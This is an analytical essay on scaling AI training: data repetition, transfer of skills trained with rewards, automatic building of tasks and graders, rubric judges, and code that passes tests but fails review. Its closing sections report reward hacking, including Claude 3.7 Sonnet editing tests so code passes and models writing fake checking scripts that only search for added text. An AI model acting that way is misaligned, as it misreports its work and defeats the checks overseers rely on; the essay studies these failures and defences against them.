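| Yang and colleagues | 3 billion | 10 and 50 billion | generated documents beat 20 passes | 660 times |
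| Qin and colleagues | 14–600 million | 30 million–30 billion | repetition worth at most about 5 times the text, for the largest model with 12 billion tokens | 1,100 times |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 15 million–1 billion | 50 million–6 billion | weight decay cuts overfitting penalty by 70% | 5,500 times |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 150 million–1.4 billion | 200 million–1.6 billion | ensemble worth 3.75 times the text | 21,000 times |
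| Xu and colleagues | 72 million–1.4 billion | 100–400 million | hidden tokens worth 1.3 times the text | 83,000 times |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | 300 million | 200 million | rewriting worth 1.48 to 1.80 times the text | 165,000 times |

The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already counts each distinct token about three times. If ensembling multiplied that stock by another 3.75, and rewriting multiplied the result by 1.80, it would be equivalent to about 2,000 trillion tokens. That would postpone the shortage by a little over two years if training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, or by almost five years if they grew at their recent pace. If Qin and colleagues' formula held at this scale instead, R* would be only about 0.1 for 100 trillion distinct tokens. Repeating those tokens would then make them equivalent to only about 110 trillion, a far smaller gain than the forecast assumed.

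Nobody has published an experiment large enough to show which of these figures is right. But even the low one is more than three times what DeepSeek used, so a developer with access to most of the usable web can still scale up its training. The high figure requires a lot of spare compute, so it is less relevant to Davidson's software explosion, in which compute barely grows.

These methods do little to address DePue's complaint about coverage. Repetition, weight decay and ensembling extract more from documents a developer already has, and rewriting rearranges what those documents contain. If no web page contains an accounts department's sense of which invoices to query, paraphrases of web pages won't contain it either. A model can work out some things that nobody wrote down, and a program can confirm them in maths or code, but no such program exists for judging which invoices to query.

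These methods could be more useful for skills with little recorded data than for general pretraining. The experiments used only a few hundred million tokens, far fewer than a leading model is trained on, but one company's files on one kind of work could plausibly be about that size. The maths test also suggests that, with careful training, a small specialised collection can be as useful as a much larger one.

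## Whether skills trained by rewards carry over to other tasks

Reed believes that RL adds skills one at a time. If that is right, every occupation needs its own tasks or its own records of people at work, and developers need far more tasks than if learning one skill also taught others. Suppose that training a model for one occupation takes 5,000 tasks at $1,000 each, or $5 million. A thousand occupations would take five million tasks, close to the 6.6 million implied by Mechanize's estimate, and cost $5 billion. But if training for one occupation also taught the model what it needed for nine others, 500,000 tasks would be enough, and people could check them much more easily.

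A model that has learned to shop on Amazon will probably manage eBay, but going from shopping to maths is much harder. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that much of the evidence that RL generalises concerns transfer between similar tasks. The number of tasks a developer needs depends mostly on transfer between very different ones. Davidson's claim was about reusing a method of learning in a new field, which is a separate issue from reusing a trained model.

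### Training on one subject and testing on others

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found unusually broad transfer. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had only been pretrained, on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained only on competition maths, with a program checking its final answers. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 71.6% to 79.8%. Its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although its training problems contained almost no programming.

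Another copy of the model was trained on ordinary chat requests. A reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer scored the replies, without any correct answers to compare them with. This copy reached 79.2% on MATH500 and 82.3% on HumanEval, so the choice of training tasks made little difference to performance in maths and code.

The type of training made a large difference to conversation. On AlpacaEval, which estimates how often a judge prefers a model's replies to a reference model's, the starting model won 4.3% of comparisons, the maths copy 29.9% and the chat copy 61.2%. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, won 30.3%, so more checkable questions did not make up for the lack of a grader that could judge a conversation.

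Yin and colleagues also fine-tuned one copy to imitate 5,000 worked maths solutions, and its MATH500 score fell to 65.8%. The same copy scored 10.1% on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions on which guessing would score 25%, so many of its answers were probably unusable rather than wrong. This makes the result better evidence of a bad fine-tuning run than of a weakness in recorded data relative to rewards.

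Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, started from the same Qwen model and got a much less even result. They trained it with GRPO on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects, then tested it on all four. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The gains in percentage points were:

| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
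|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on any of the tasks improved the model's maths scores. Its logic and puzzle scores improved much less unless it practised those tasks directly. A copy trained on logic went from 21% to 98% on the logic test, while one trained on maths reached only 30%.

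The team guesses that Qwen's pretraining text included a great deal of maths, some science and little of the other two, so RL on any subject could bring out maths ability that the model already had. They didn't examine the pretraining text to check. If they are right, training with rewards carries over best to skills that recorded data already covers well, and least to poorly recorded occupations, where developers would most like it to save them work.

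The order of training can matter too. In a separate set of runs, a model that trained on science and then on maths saw its science score fall from 38.3% to 25.4%. A model that trained on maths, science and logic together scored 95.4% on logic, against 88.1% for one that trained on logic alone. A developer that adds occupations one at a time may therefore have to keep training on the old tasks so that the model doesn't lose some of what it learned from them.

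### Gains that come from the answer format

Some of these gains probably have little to do with reasoning. The same Qwen model started at about 40% on MATH500 in Yang and colleagues' experiment and at 71.6% in Yin and colleagues', so the two teams must have prompted or marked it differently. On GPQA, Yang and colleagues' copies started at 8% to 11%, well below what guessing would get, and the copy trained on maths finished at 19.6%, still below guessing. A model that scores this low is mostly failing to give an answer the grader can read, and practice on any subject with a similar answer format would help with that. The nine-point gain in science after maths training may therefore not reflect any improvement at science.

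*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to produce mathematical counterexamples, which a program checked, and then tested it on MATH500. Before training, the model scored 13%, largely because it ignored the required answer format. Fine-tuning on examples taught it the format and raised the score to 55%. RL then raised it to 65%, and only this ten-point gain looks much like transferred reasoning.

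Yin and colleagues checked whether better formatting could explain their maths result. Their starting model reasoned correctly but formatted the answer badly on only 1.8% of the problems, so better formatting can't explain a gain of eight points. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6%. The programming result is harder to interpret. All eight RL runs gained between 19 and 26 points on HumanEval, whatever tasks they used for training, as we would expect if the models had all learned something simple about how to present an answer. But a copy fine-tuned on 5,000 conversations should have learned that too, and it reached only 64.6%.

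### Law, medicine and online shopping

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, report the most discouraging average. They compared 18 published models with their pre-RL versions on 16 benchmarks covering maths, code, and questions that depend on specialist knowledge, mainly in law, medicine and finance. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 points in the others.

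Three of the 18 models lost more than 23 points each outside their own subjects, and they account for the entire average loss. The other 15 gained 1.3 points on average, though nine of them got worse. Eight of the 18 also got worse in their own subjects, so some of these models were poor examples of RL training.

In a cleaner test, Hu and colleagues themselves trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 40,000 problems from one field at a time. Maths training also helped with code, but it lowered scores in law, medicine and finance. The model gained 3.1 points in maths and lost 1.8 points across everything else. When they started from Llama-3.2-3B instead, maths training raised the score outside maths by 1.4 points.

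They attribute the pattern to the structure of the reasoning. Maths and code both proceed by exact steps, while a legal question may involve weighing conflicting evidence in a long document. This is plausible, but it doesn't easily explain why the model trained on specialist knowledge got better at maths and worse at specialist knowledge. That result suggests a problem with the specialist tasks or their grading.

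Liu and colleagues studied agents that take many actions instead of answering a question. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Its success rate there rose from 25.8% to 73%, but its success rate in WebShop, a simulated online shop, fell from 34.4% to 15.2%.

But the model had only just learned to shop, in 20 steps of RL that raised its score from almost zero, so part of the fall is the loss of a very recent skill. The team also tried a version that first trained on recorded attempts from the shop, the household and a simulated science laboratory. After household training, this version's shopping score fell only from 38.3% to 30.5%. Most of the shop and household recordings didn't need an expert, because the model had produced them itself and the team had kept the failures. The recordings seem to have protected the skills they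 covered at the expense of others. Shop training barely changed the original model's score on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, but it cut the score of the version with recordings from 14.1% to 9.0%. After training in any one environment, that version scored lower in the other three.

Training on Sokoban damaged other skills less than training in the household simulation did, although pushing boxes around a grid looks much less like real work. Liu and colleagues suggest that the best environments give the model a lot to read at each step and require long plans. To test whether more text helps, they added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions in half of the attempts. A model trained this way in the shop scored 25.8% on household chores, compared with 17.0% without the added details and 21.9% before training. In the other eight such tests with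 added details, scores were still lower than before training.

The team acknowledges that four environments are too few to establish a rule. If the rule holds, a developer who wants a model with broad skills shouldn't pay mainly for realism. An expensive replica of Slack would be worth buying to teach a model to use Slack, but perhaps not to teach it broader skills.

### Why the studies disagree

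Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the models' earlier training. Yin and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used a model fresh from pretraining, with unused maths ability and poor habits in answering questions, so practice on almost anything helped. The main model in Hu and colleagues' experiment had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1, and Meta's model had already learned to follow instructions. These models had already made the easy general improvements, so their remaining gains were more specific.

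The tests also differ in the skills they require. Careful, extended reasoning helps with both maths problems and short programming problems. Shopping and household chores depend more on knowing which actions are available and what they do, and a model doesn't learn that for one environment by practising in another.

The narrower results are probably the better guide to leading developers' models, which are well past the easy improvements. I hold that view loosely because these experiments used small models that mostly practised one subject at a time, whereas leading developers train very large models on many subjects together.

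Barber and Denain's interviews offer a little evidence from the industry. The founder of one environment company said that maths tasks don't transfer as well to other capabilities, and another interviewee thought maths might be a shrinking part of the market. The founder's view seems to conflict with the experiments in which maths training improved coding, but the founder may have had office work in mind, since customers increasingly want models that can do it. It is also one person's impression, and a company that builds environments has more to sell when customers want something other than maths problems. A researcher said that tasks should draw on shared skills, which suggests that buyers get some transfer but have to choose tasks for it.

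### How much information a reward contains

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a theoretical reason to expect narrow results from training with rewards. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

In pretraining, picking the next token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. A partly trained model can already guess much of this from context, so Ord estimates that each token contributes about 3 bits for most of pretraining. In RL with pass-or-fail grading, a whole attempt provides at most one bit:

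pretraining: about 3 bits per token
RL, attempts of 10,000 tokens: at most 0.0001 bits per token
RL, attempts of 1,000,000 tokens: at most 0.000001 bits per token

Ord estimates that pretraining provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times as much information per hour of training as reinforcement learning (RL), and the gap grows as tasks get longer. With pass-or-fail grading, an attempt provides a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds in 2 of 64 attempts, each attempt provides about 0.2 bits. Over the whole training of Reflection's Beam model, pretraining offered about 700,000 times as many bits as the RL attempts could with pass-or-fail grading.

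Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, since a model may not learn everything it could from either kind of training. A grader that gives partial credit can also provide more than one bit. Some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether it completed a task nearly always helps a model with that task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment helps with very little.

Ord's best guess is that RL makes up for the lack of information by being narrow. Training a DeepMind system on one Atari game usually made it harder for the system to learn another. But pretraining taught models about thousands of subjects that nobody was targeting, such as fashion advice and Ming dynasty politics, so a better score on one test used to come with improvements in many untested areas. Ord expects this connection to weaken and new models to surprise their developers with unplanned abilities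 less often.

The arithmetic alone doesn't establish that skills learned through RL are narrow, because it limits how much a model can learn, not which things it learns. A developer could spread 100 million attempts over a thousand occupations, with 100,000 attempts for each. The result would be broad, provided that the developer had tasks for all of them.

In a follow-up paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in the compute a model uses to answer. If so, training deeply in every occupation would need enormous amounts of compute as well as tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on RL scaling is thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly,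 so a skill that is too expensive to train or run this year may soon be affordable.

### A few well-aimed bits

The best reply to Ord's first argument is Beren Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Millidge at first agreed with Ord's reasoning but couldn't reconcile it with how fast RL works. RL can take a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred to a few thousand training steps, and sometimes produces a strong gain in ten.

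Millidge's speculative explanation is that RL provides very little information, but all of it concerns the task. When a model is pretrained on a record of someone fixing a bug, it has to predict every token, including variable names and passing remarks, though only a few tokens affect whether the fix works. A pass-or-fail reward depends only on whether the fix works. Millidge supports this explanation by comparing RL with training a model to imitate its own successful attempts. Millidge says imitation works less well, even though it provides a signal on every token. This would be strange if the number of bits mattered most.

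The reply assumes a perfect grader, and Millidge explicitly sets aside the problem of bad ones. When a grader has a flaw, the few bits of information RL provides train the model to exploit that flaw as precisely as they would otherwise train the intended skill.

Millidge concedes nearly all of Ord's claims about transfer. Millidge writes that RL "does not magically generalize far", and that a model's abilities are uneven because developers reward some tasks and not others. Millidge adds that pretraining doesn't generalise far either, and only appears to because the text covers so many subjects. RL can also take a model only slightly beyond what it already knows.

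Ord and Millidge disagree about whether RL is inefficient, but both expect it to improve mainly the skills that developers target. Millidge thinks developers can make RL broader by adding more varied tasks, much as varied text made pretraining broad. But the text developers collected for pretraining was already varied, whereas someone has to build variety into RL tasks.

### What uneven performance can reveal

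Current agents perform unevenly across tasks. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Narrow training would explain the gap between the two percentages if OpenAI gave its agents plenty of practice at tasks like monitoring and little at serving code. General transfer would explain it equally well if serving code is harder, since an ability that improves on every task still produces higher scores on easy tasks than on hard ones. Outsiders don't know which tasks OpenAI trained on, so they can't use the two percentages to tell which explanation is right.

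The changes over time are slightly more informative. Between March and October 2026, the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, and the rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The ratio of successes to failures rose 2.9-fold for the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold for the longer ones. A general improvement would produce similar gains like these, but OpenAI may also have trained on tasks of both lengths, and each group mixes many kinds of work.

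The two explanations lead to different predictions about serving code. Two general improvements that each tripled the number of successes per failure would raise the success rate from 25% to 50% and then to 75%, even if OpenAI never built a task for that kind of work. If training is narrow, the rate should stay near 25% until someone builds such a task.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on a wider range of work, using real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

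This is a large improvement in 13 months, but we can't tell from a single average how it came about. With a score of 41.3%, the agent could be succeeding at about two-fifths of every kind of project, which would suggest general ability that is still growing. It could also be succeeding at almost everything in some kinds of work and failing at almost everything in others. Developers were buying and building RL environments throughout those 13 months, so many narrow gains could have produced the same score.

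A developer could settle much of this question by leaving one occupation out of its RL tasks for several generations of models and publishing each generation's scores for that occupation. If those scores rose nearly as fast as the scores for other occupations, the developer could stop trying to build tasks for every job.

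## Whether good tasks and graders can be produced automatically

Skills learned through RL don't reliably carry over between very different kinds of work, so developers will probably need tasks for many occupations. People charge $200 to $2,000 to build each task, and supervisors who can check the results are hard to find. If models could build sound tasks for their successors, the supply would grow with computing power and reward design would stop being scarce. Models already build software tasks by the hundred thousand, but it is unclear how many are sound.

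### Checking an answer and finding one

The hope is that good tasks and graders can be produced automatically, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an earlier DeepSeek model, gives the example of planning a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, that day's restaurant bills must stay under 350 yuan, both restaurants need at least 4.0 stars, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. Other limits apply if the hotel is cheaper.

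Suppose there are 10 cities, each with 20 hotels, 50 restaurants and 20 attractions. There are then about 10 million ways to plan a day with one hotel, two restaurants and one attraction, and about 10²¹ ways to plan three days. A program can still check a finished plan with a few dozen comparisons.

DeepSeek had a model write both tasks and the programs that check them. The model collected the data, wrote tools for searching it, and wrote an easy task with a solution and a checking program. It then made the task harder in steps, updating the solution and the checker each time, so it never had to solve the hardest version from scratch. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its own model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

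Another way to get a hard task with a known answer is to break something that works. SWE-smith, a public collection of 59,136 coding tasks, consists of bugs introduced into 128 real code repositories. But *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that training a coding model on this collection required filtering the tasks further and adding safeguards against reward hacking.

Checking is harder when nobody can write down everything that matters. The travel program can confirm that a plan meets the listed conditions, but not that anyone would enjoy the trip. The difficulty also depends on what has to be checked. One failing input is enough to show that a program has a bug, but showing that it has none means covering every input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Ordinary tests therefore cover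 only a sample, so code can pass them all and still be wrong.

### How one pipeline builds coding tasks

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, describe a pipeline called OpenSWE that turns pull requests into training tasks. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, often with tests and a link to a description of the problem. The pipeline works as follows:

1. A program collects pull requests from Python projects that have at least five stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. It keeps those that link to a problem description and change more than the tests.
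2. An AI agent reads the project's documentation to find out how to install and test the software.
3. A second agent writes instructions for building a container, an isolated copy of the project with everything it needs to run.
4. A third agent writes a script that runs the relevant tests, and adds new tests where the originals leave gaps.
5. The pipeline runs the script on the code without the fix, where it must fail, and with the fix, where it must pass.
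6. A fourth agent reads the logs for shortcuts, such as a script that always reports success. It sends repairable faults back for another try and drops the rest.
7. A separate model, GLM-4.7, attempts every remaining task four times, and the team keeps the tasks with one or two successes.

The team ran about 572,000 pull requests through the pipeline on 64 machines. Two weeks later it had 45,320 working environments, or 8% of the pull requests. The final step cut these to about 9,000, or 1.6% of the original pull requests.

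That step is there because a task can pass the before-and-after check and still be useless. In one of the team's examples, the description required checking a full version identifier, but checking the first seven characters was enough to pass the test. In another, the description named the file and the exact text to change, so there was almost nothing left to solve.

Building the environments cost $891,000, and the attempts and filtering cost another $576,000. That comes to about $20 per working environment, or $163 for each one the team kept, which is less than the cheapest human-built tasks cost. But programmers had already described the problems, fixed them and usually written tests, all for free. The low price depends on such records, which DePue says most professions lack. An accounts department, for example, has no public archive of this kind.

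Fu and colleagues used the tasks for supervised fine-tuning, not RL, training models to imitate about 13,000 of GLM-4.7's successful attempts. They tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems that people had screened for faulty tests. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights solved 62.4%, compared with 50.2% when trained on tasks from the older SWE-rebench collection. The difference was much smaller for a 72-billion-weight model, which solved 66.0% compared with 63.4%. Because GLM-4.7 supplied the solutions, these results are evidence that automatically produced tasks help transfer skills from one model to another, but weaker evidence that a model could use them to surpass the model that supplied the solutions.

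### Filtering and revising the tasks

The best evidence from RL comes from the Chinese company Xiaomi. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that needs only source code. An agent finds a working feature in a public project, removes its code, and describes how the feature should behave. It then writes tests by running the original code and recording the results. The pipeline doesn't need pull requests, though people still wrote the original feature.

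The filtering is unusually thorough. The tests must fail twice on the incomplete code and pass four times on the original, which exposes tests that give inconsistent results. One agent searches the environment for leaked copies of the answer. Another reviews four attempted solutions to check whether the tests accepted bad ones or rejected good ones. Finally, a strong model attempts each task several times, and the team keeps only the tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

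Ye and colleagues trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on the resulting 5,545 tasks with GRPO. Its score on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose from 63.7% to 72.2%. They also trained copies on smaller sets and on about 8,000 tasks that had skipped the cleaning and filtering:

| Training tasks | DeepSWE, an outside test of bug fixing | Xiaomi's own held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
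| None | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| 1,000 filtered | 17.6% | 41.3% |
| 3,000 filtered | 19.1% | 43.2% |
| 5,545 filtered | 21.7% | 44.7% |
| 8,000 unfiltered | 17.1% | 40.2% |

A thousand filtered tasks gave slightly better results than eight thousand unfiltered ones. On a third test, SWE-bench Pro, the full filtered set scored only 0.6 points higher than the unfiltered one. The filter also selects tasks of suitable difficulty, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from removing bad graders.

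Bad tasks can also harm training. *Agent World Model* (2026) points out that when a fault in the environment makes a task impossible, the model is penalised for correct actions. In the paper's comparison of models that build environments, the code worked in 99% of the environments built by Claude 4.5 and 77% of those built by an open Qwen model, which also left more bugs. This is encouraging for automation, since better models should build better tasks.

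A builder can also revise a weak task instead of discarding it. In *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), each task is to write a whole software project from a description, and an agent revises the task to raise this score:

quality = validity × coupling × scope

Validity is 1 if the original project passes the tests and an empty one fails, and 0 otherwise. Coupling measures how much the project's functions depend on one another, and scope increases with the amount of code and the number of outside packages the project uses. The agent can compute all three without running a model on the task, which is a considerable saving when one attempt means writing a whole project.

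Training on these tasks raised a Qwen model's score on a benchmark of the same kind from 23.8% to 46.4%. Without the revisions, it reached 41.3%, so most of the gain did not depend on them. The trained model still scored below Qwen3.8-Max (55.9%), the larger model that had built the tasks and supplied the solutions it imitated.

Writing a task can be very cheap, but finding out whether it is any good is expensive. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) reports that several methods each used between 2.27 and 2.88 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments. At the $15 per million tokens that Erdil and colleagues assumed, that is about 40 cents per environment. One training attempt at 100,000 tokens would cost $1.50, so for tasks like these, writing the task costs less than attempting it once.

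### How many tasks developers report

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, disclose some of their environment totals. The largest comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) narrowed 33.3 million pull requests to about a million and built 807,693 environments from them. RL on tasks from this collection raised a small Qwen model's score on a multilingual bug-fixing test from about 32% to 42%.

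Other reports give smaller figures. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) lists 50,000 verified environments from over 15,000 repositories and reports that 40% of attempts to build one succeeded. *GLM-5* (2026) lists over 10,000 software environments in nine programming languages. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes RL on more than 100,000 coding tasks and also lists 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 general ones. DeepSeek's report lists 24,667 coding tasks, 50,275 search tasks and 4,417 general ones.

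Alibaba's total is about an eighth of the 6.6 million day-long tasks that Mechanize's estimate implies. Its share of the labour is probably much smaller, because fixing one bug rarely takes a day. If the average task took an hour, the collection would represent 92 years of continuous work, compared with 6,000 years for Mechanize's estimate. The collections also lean heavily toward software and search, where answers are easiest to check, so they are weak evidence that developers could automatically build tasks based on the work of an accounts department or a law firm.

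### Mathematics, where the grader is nearly perfect

Mathematics has the best grader. Proofs can be written in a programming language called Lean, and a computer checks that each step follows from the ones before, so a persuasive but faulty argument fails. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match what mathematicians meant, but people can check the statement themselves, because it is usually far shorter than the proof.

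In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that had gone unproved since 1859. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

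Scott Aaronson's essay *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes another such result, OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to hard problems. That proof also has a Lean version. On the forum LessWrong, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

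Other fields with a grader this good may not progress as quickly, because mathematics has other advantages. Its textbooks and papers spell out the reasoning as well as the results, so pretraining covers it well. A model can also attempt a problem without a laboratory, customers or a copy of a website. The Riemann proof also had human help, so it is a poor test of what a model and a grader can do alone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

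A proof checker can score attempts during training, reject wrong steps while a model searches for a proof, or certify the finished result. Lean certified the finished Riemann proof, but that doesn't show how much it contributed to Claude's training. Models have also improved a great deal at work with much worse graders, including the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so something besides the grader must be helping. A cleaner test of the grader's effect would be to train two copies of a model on the same problems with the same compute, one with Lean as the grader and one with a grader that makes mistakes.

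Even a perfect grader doesn't supply suitable problems. A model could generate millions of formal statements, and Lean would correctly accept or reject every attempted proof. But if the model never proves a statement, it learns nothing from it, because every attempt scores zero. Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is important, so somebody still has to decide what is worth proving.

### Rubrics and model judges

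Most work has no automatic checker like Lean. The usual substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, which a language model uses to grade the answer. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give five points for advising emergency care and three for asking about medication, and subtract four for a confident diagnosis. An answer that advises emergency care, doesn't ask about medication, and makes a confident diagnosis would score 1 out of 8.

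Rubrics let experts pass on their judgement without marking every attempt, because a model can apply one rubric to thousands of attempts. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) reports that OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for HealthBench, its test of answers to medical questions. But every new kind of question still needs someone who knows what a good answer contains.

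In its work on "deliberative alignment", OpenAI used RL to make models safer without making them refuse reasonable requests. A judge model scored answers against a rubric, and all the training data was synthetic. Patel and AJ report that the training generalised well to unfamiliar safety situations. This is reasonable evidence that training with a rubric can produce behaviour that no program could check, though they describe no comparison with another kind of grader. Safety is also a favourable subject because the developer decides what counts as correct, which it can't do for legal advice.

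A model can also grade answers without a rubric, by predicting which one people would prefer. Yin and colleagues trained their chat model this way, and its AlpacaEval score rose by a large margin. But AlpacaEval also uses a language model as its judge, so some of that gain may reflect biases the two models share and human readers don't.

Chen and colleagues built an agent to judge whether coding tasks were sound, and it agreed with human labels 78.7% of the time. A judge with that accuracy can still be useful if it only has to filter tasks. If 70,000 of 100,000 tasks are sound, and the judge is right 79% of the time about both sound and unsound ones, it keeps 55,300 sound tasks and 6,300 unsound ones. This raises the share of sound tasks from 70% to about 90%. The developer loses 14,700 sound tasks but can cheaply make more.

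The same judge would be much riskier as a grader in RL, because a model in training changes in response to the judge, while a finished task doesn't. If the judge overrates long answers, for example, training will make the answers longer. The model learns to produce whatever the judge overrates, so the judge's mistakes are no longer random noise.

Some builders doubt that models can replace experts in this work. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for training models to resist prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. McIntyre told Transformer that the work depends on skilled attackers, that the supply of them is limited, and that a company that grows too quickly will "just produce slop". McIntyre has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is consistent with the published pipelines, which work best where people have already produced working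 solutions that a model can take apart.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Even in software, work can pass the tests without being good. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the difference by asking four maintainers of three well-known Python projects to review 296 AI-written code changes. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The changes addressed problems from SWE-bench Verified and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR did not tell the reviewers whether a person or a model had written each change.

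Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would count as 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Across all the problems, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader.

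Some rejected changes were just untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the problem. These are clear grading errors, because the code passed the tests but didn't work.

Reed's claim about maintainers rests on this evidence, which doesn't show that the models were incapable of better work. They had one try and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a change after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study is more than a year old. METR found weak evidence that the gap was widening, but the trend largely disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available when released.

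Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request for one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. METR found this for only 1 of the 27 SWE-bench Verified problems it checked, but people had already screened that benchmark for such tests. Unscreened collections probably contain more of them.

The false passes do more harm in RL than in a benchmark, where they only make the score misleading. Suppose 32 of 64 attempts pass the tests, and a maintainer would reject 16 of those. GRPO gives every passing attempt the same advantage of +1, so training reinforces the 16 bad solutions as strongly as the 16 good ones. The model gets better at passing tests but learns nothing about which passing solutions a maintainer would accept. A developer could add a rubric based on the maintainers' complaints, but a model judge would then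 have to recognise those faults reliably.

### Reward hacking in simulated training

The models in the maintainer study may simply have written mediocre code, whereas reward hacking exploits a flaw in the grader or the environment. Patel and AJ describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet similarly edited tests to make its code pass. Anthropic reported far less of this behavior in Claude 4 after improving its environments and reward signals and monitoring training more closely.

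Barber and Denain write that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, but that their interviewees still named reward hacking as a top concern. One reason is that a stronger model can find flaws in a grader that a weaker one would miss, so a grader that works for one generation of models may not work for the next.

Models also cheat when their job is to build the grader. Chen and colleagues gave nine models 320 pull requests and asked each to write a script that fails on the broken code and passes on the repaired code. Some scripts never ran the code and only searched the files for text that the repair had added. Such a script meets the requirement, but a model could pass it by pasting in the right words. Depending on the model, about 4% to 12% of the scripts that appeared to work did this. The rate was about 8% for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the general-purpose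 models at this task. These models date from 2025 and early 2026, and another model identified the cheating scripts, so the true rates may differ.

Chen and colleagues responded by running the detector during construction and making the builder start again whenever the detector flagged a test as fake. This removes the obvious cases, but retrying until the detector approves a script also selects for scripts that it wrongly approves.

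Difficulty filters make the problem harder to spot. Many developers keep a task only if a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and they take the successes as a sign that the task is possible. An impossible task can pass this filter if a model sometimes succeeds by cheating. If 1 of 64 attempts then finds the exploit during training, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of √63, or about +7.9. Because no attempt succeeds honestly, the exploit is the only behaviour that training reinforces. Ye and colleagues guard against this by having one agent look for exploits and another read the successful solutions, which adds to the cost of every task they keep.

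## How much user data helps models at present

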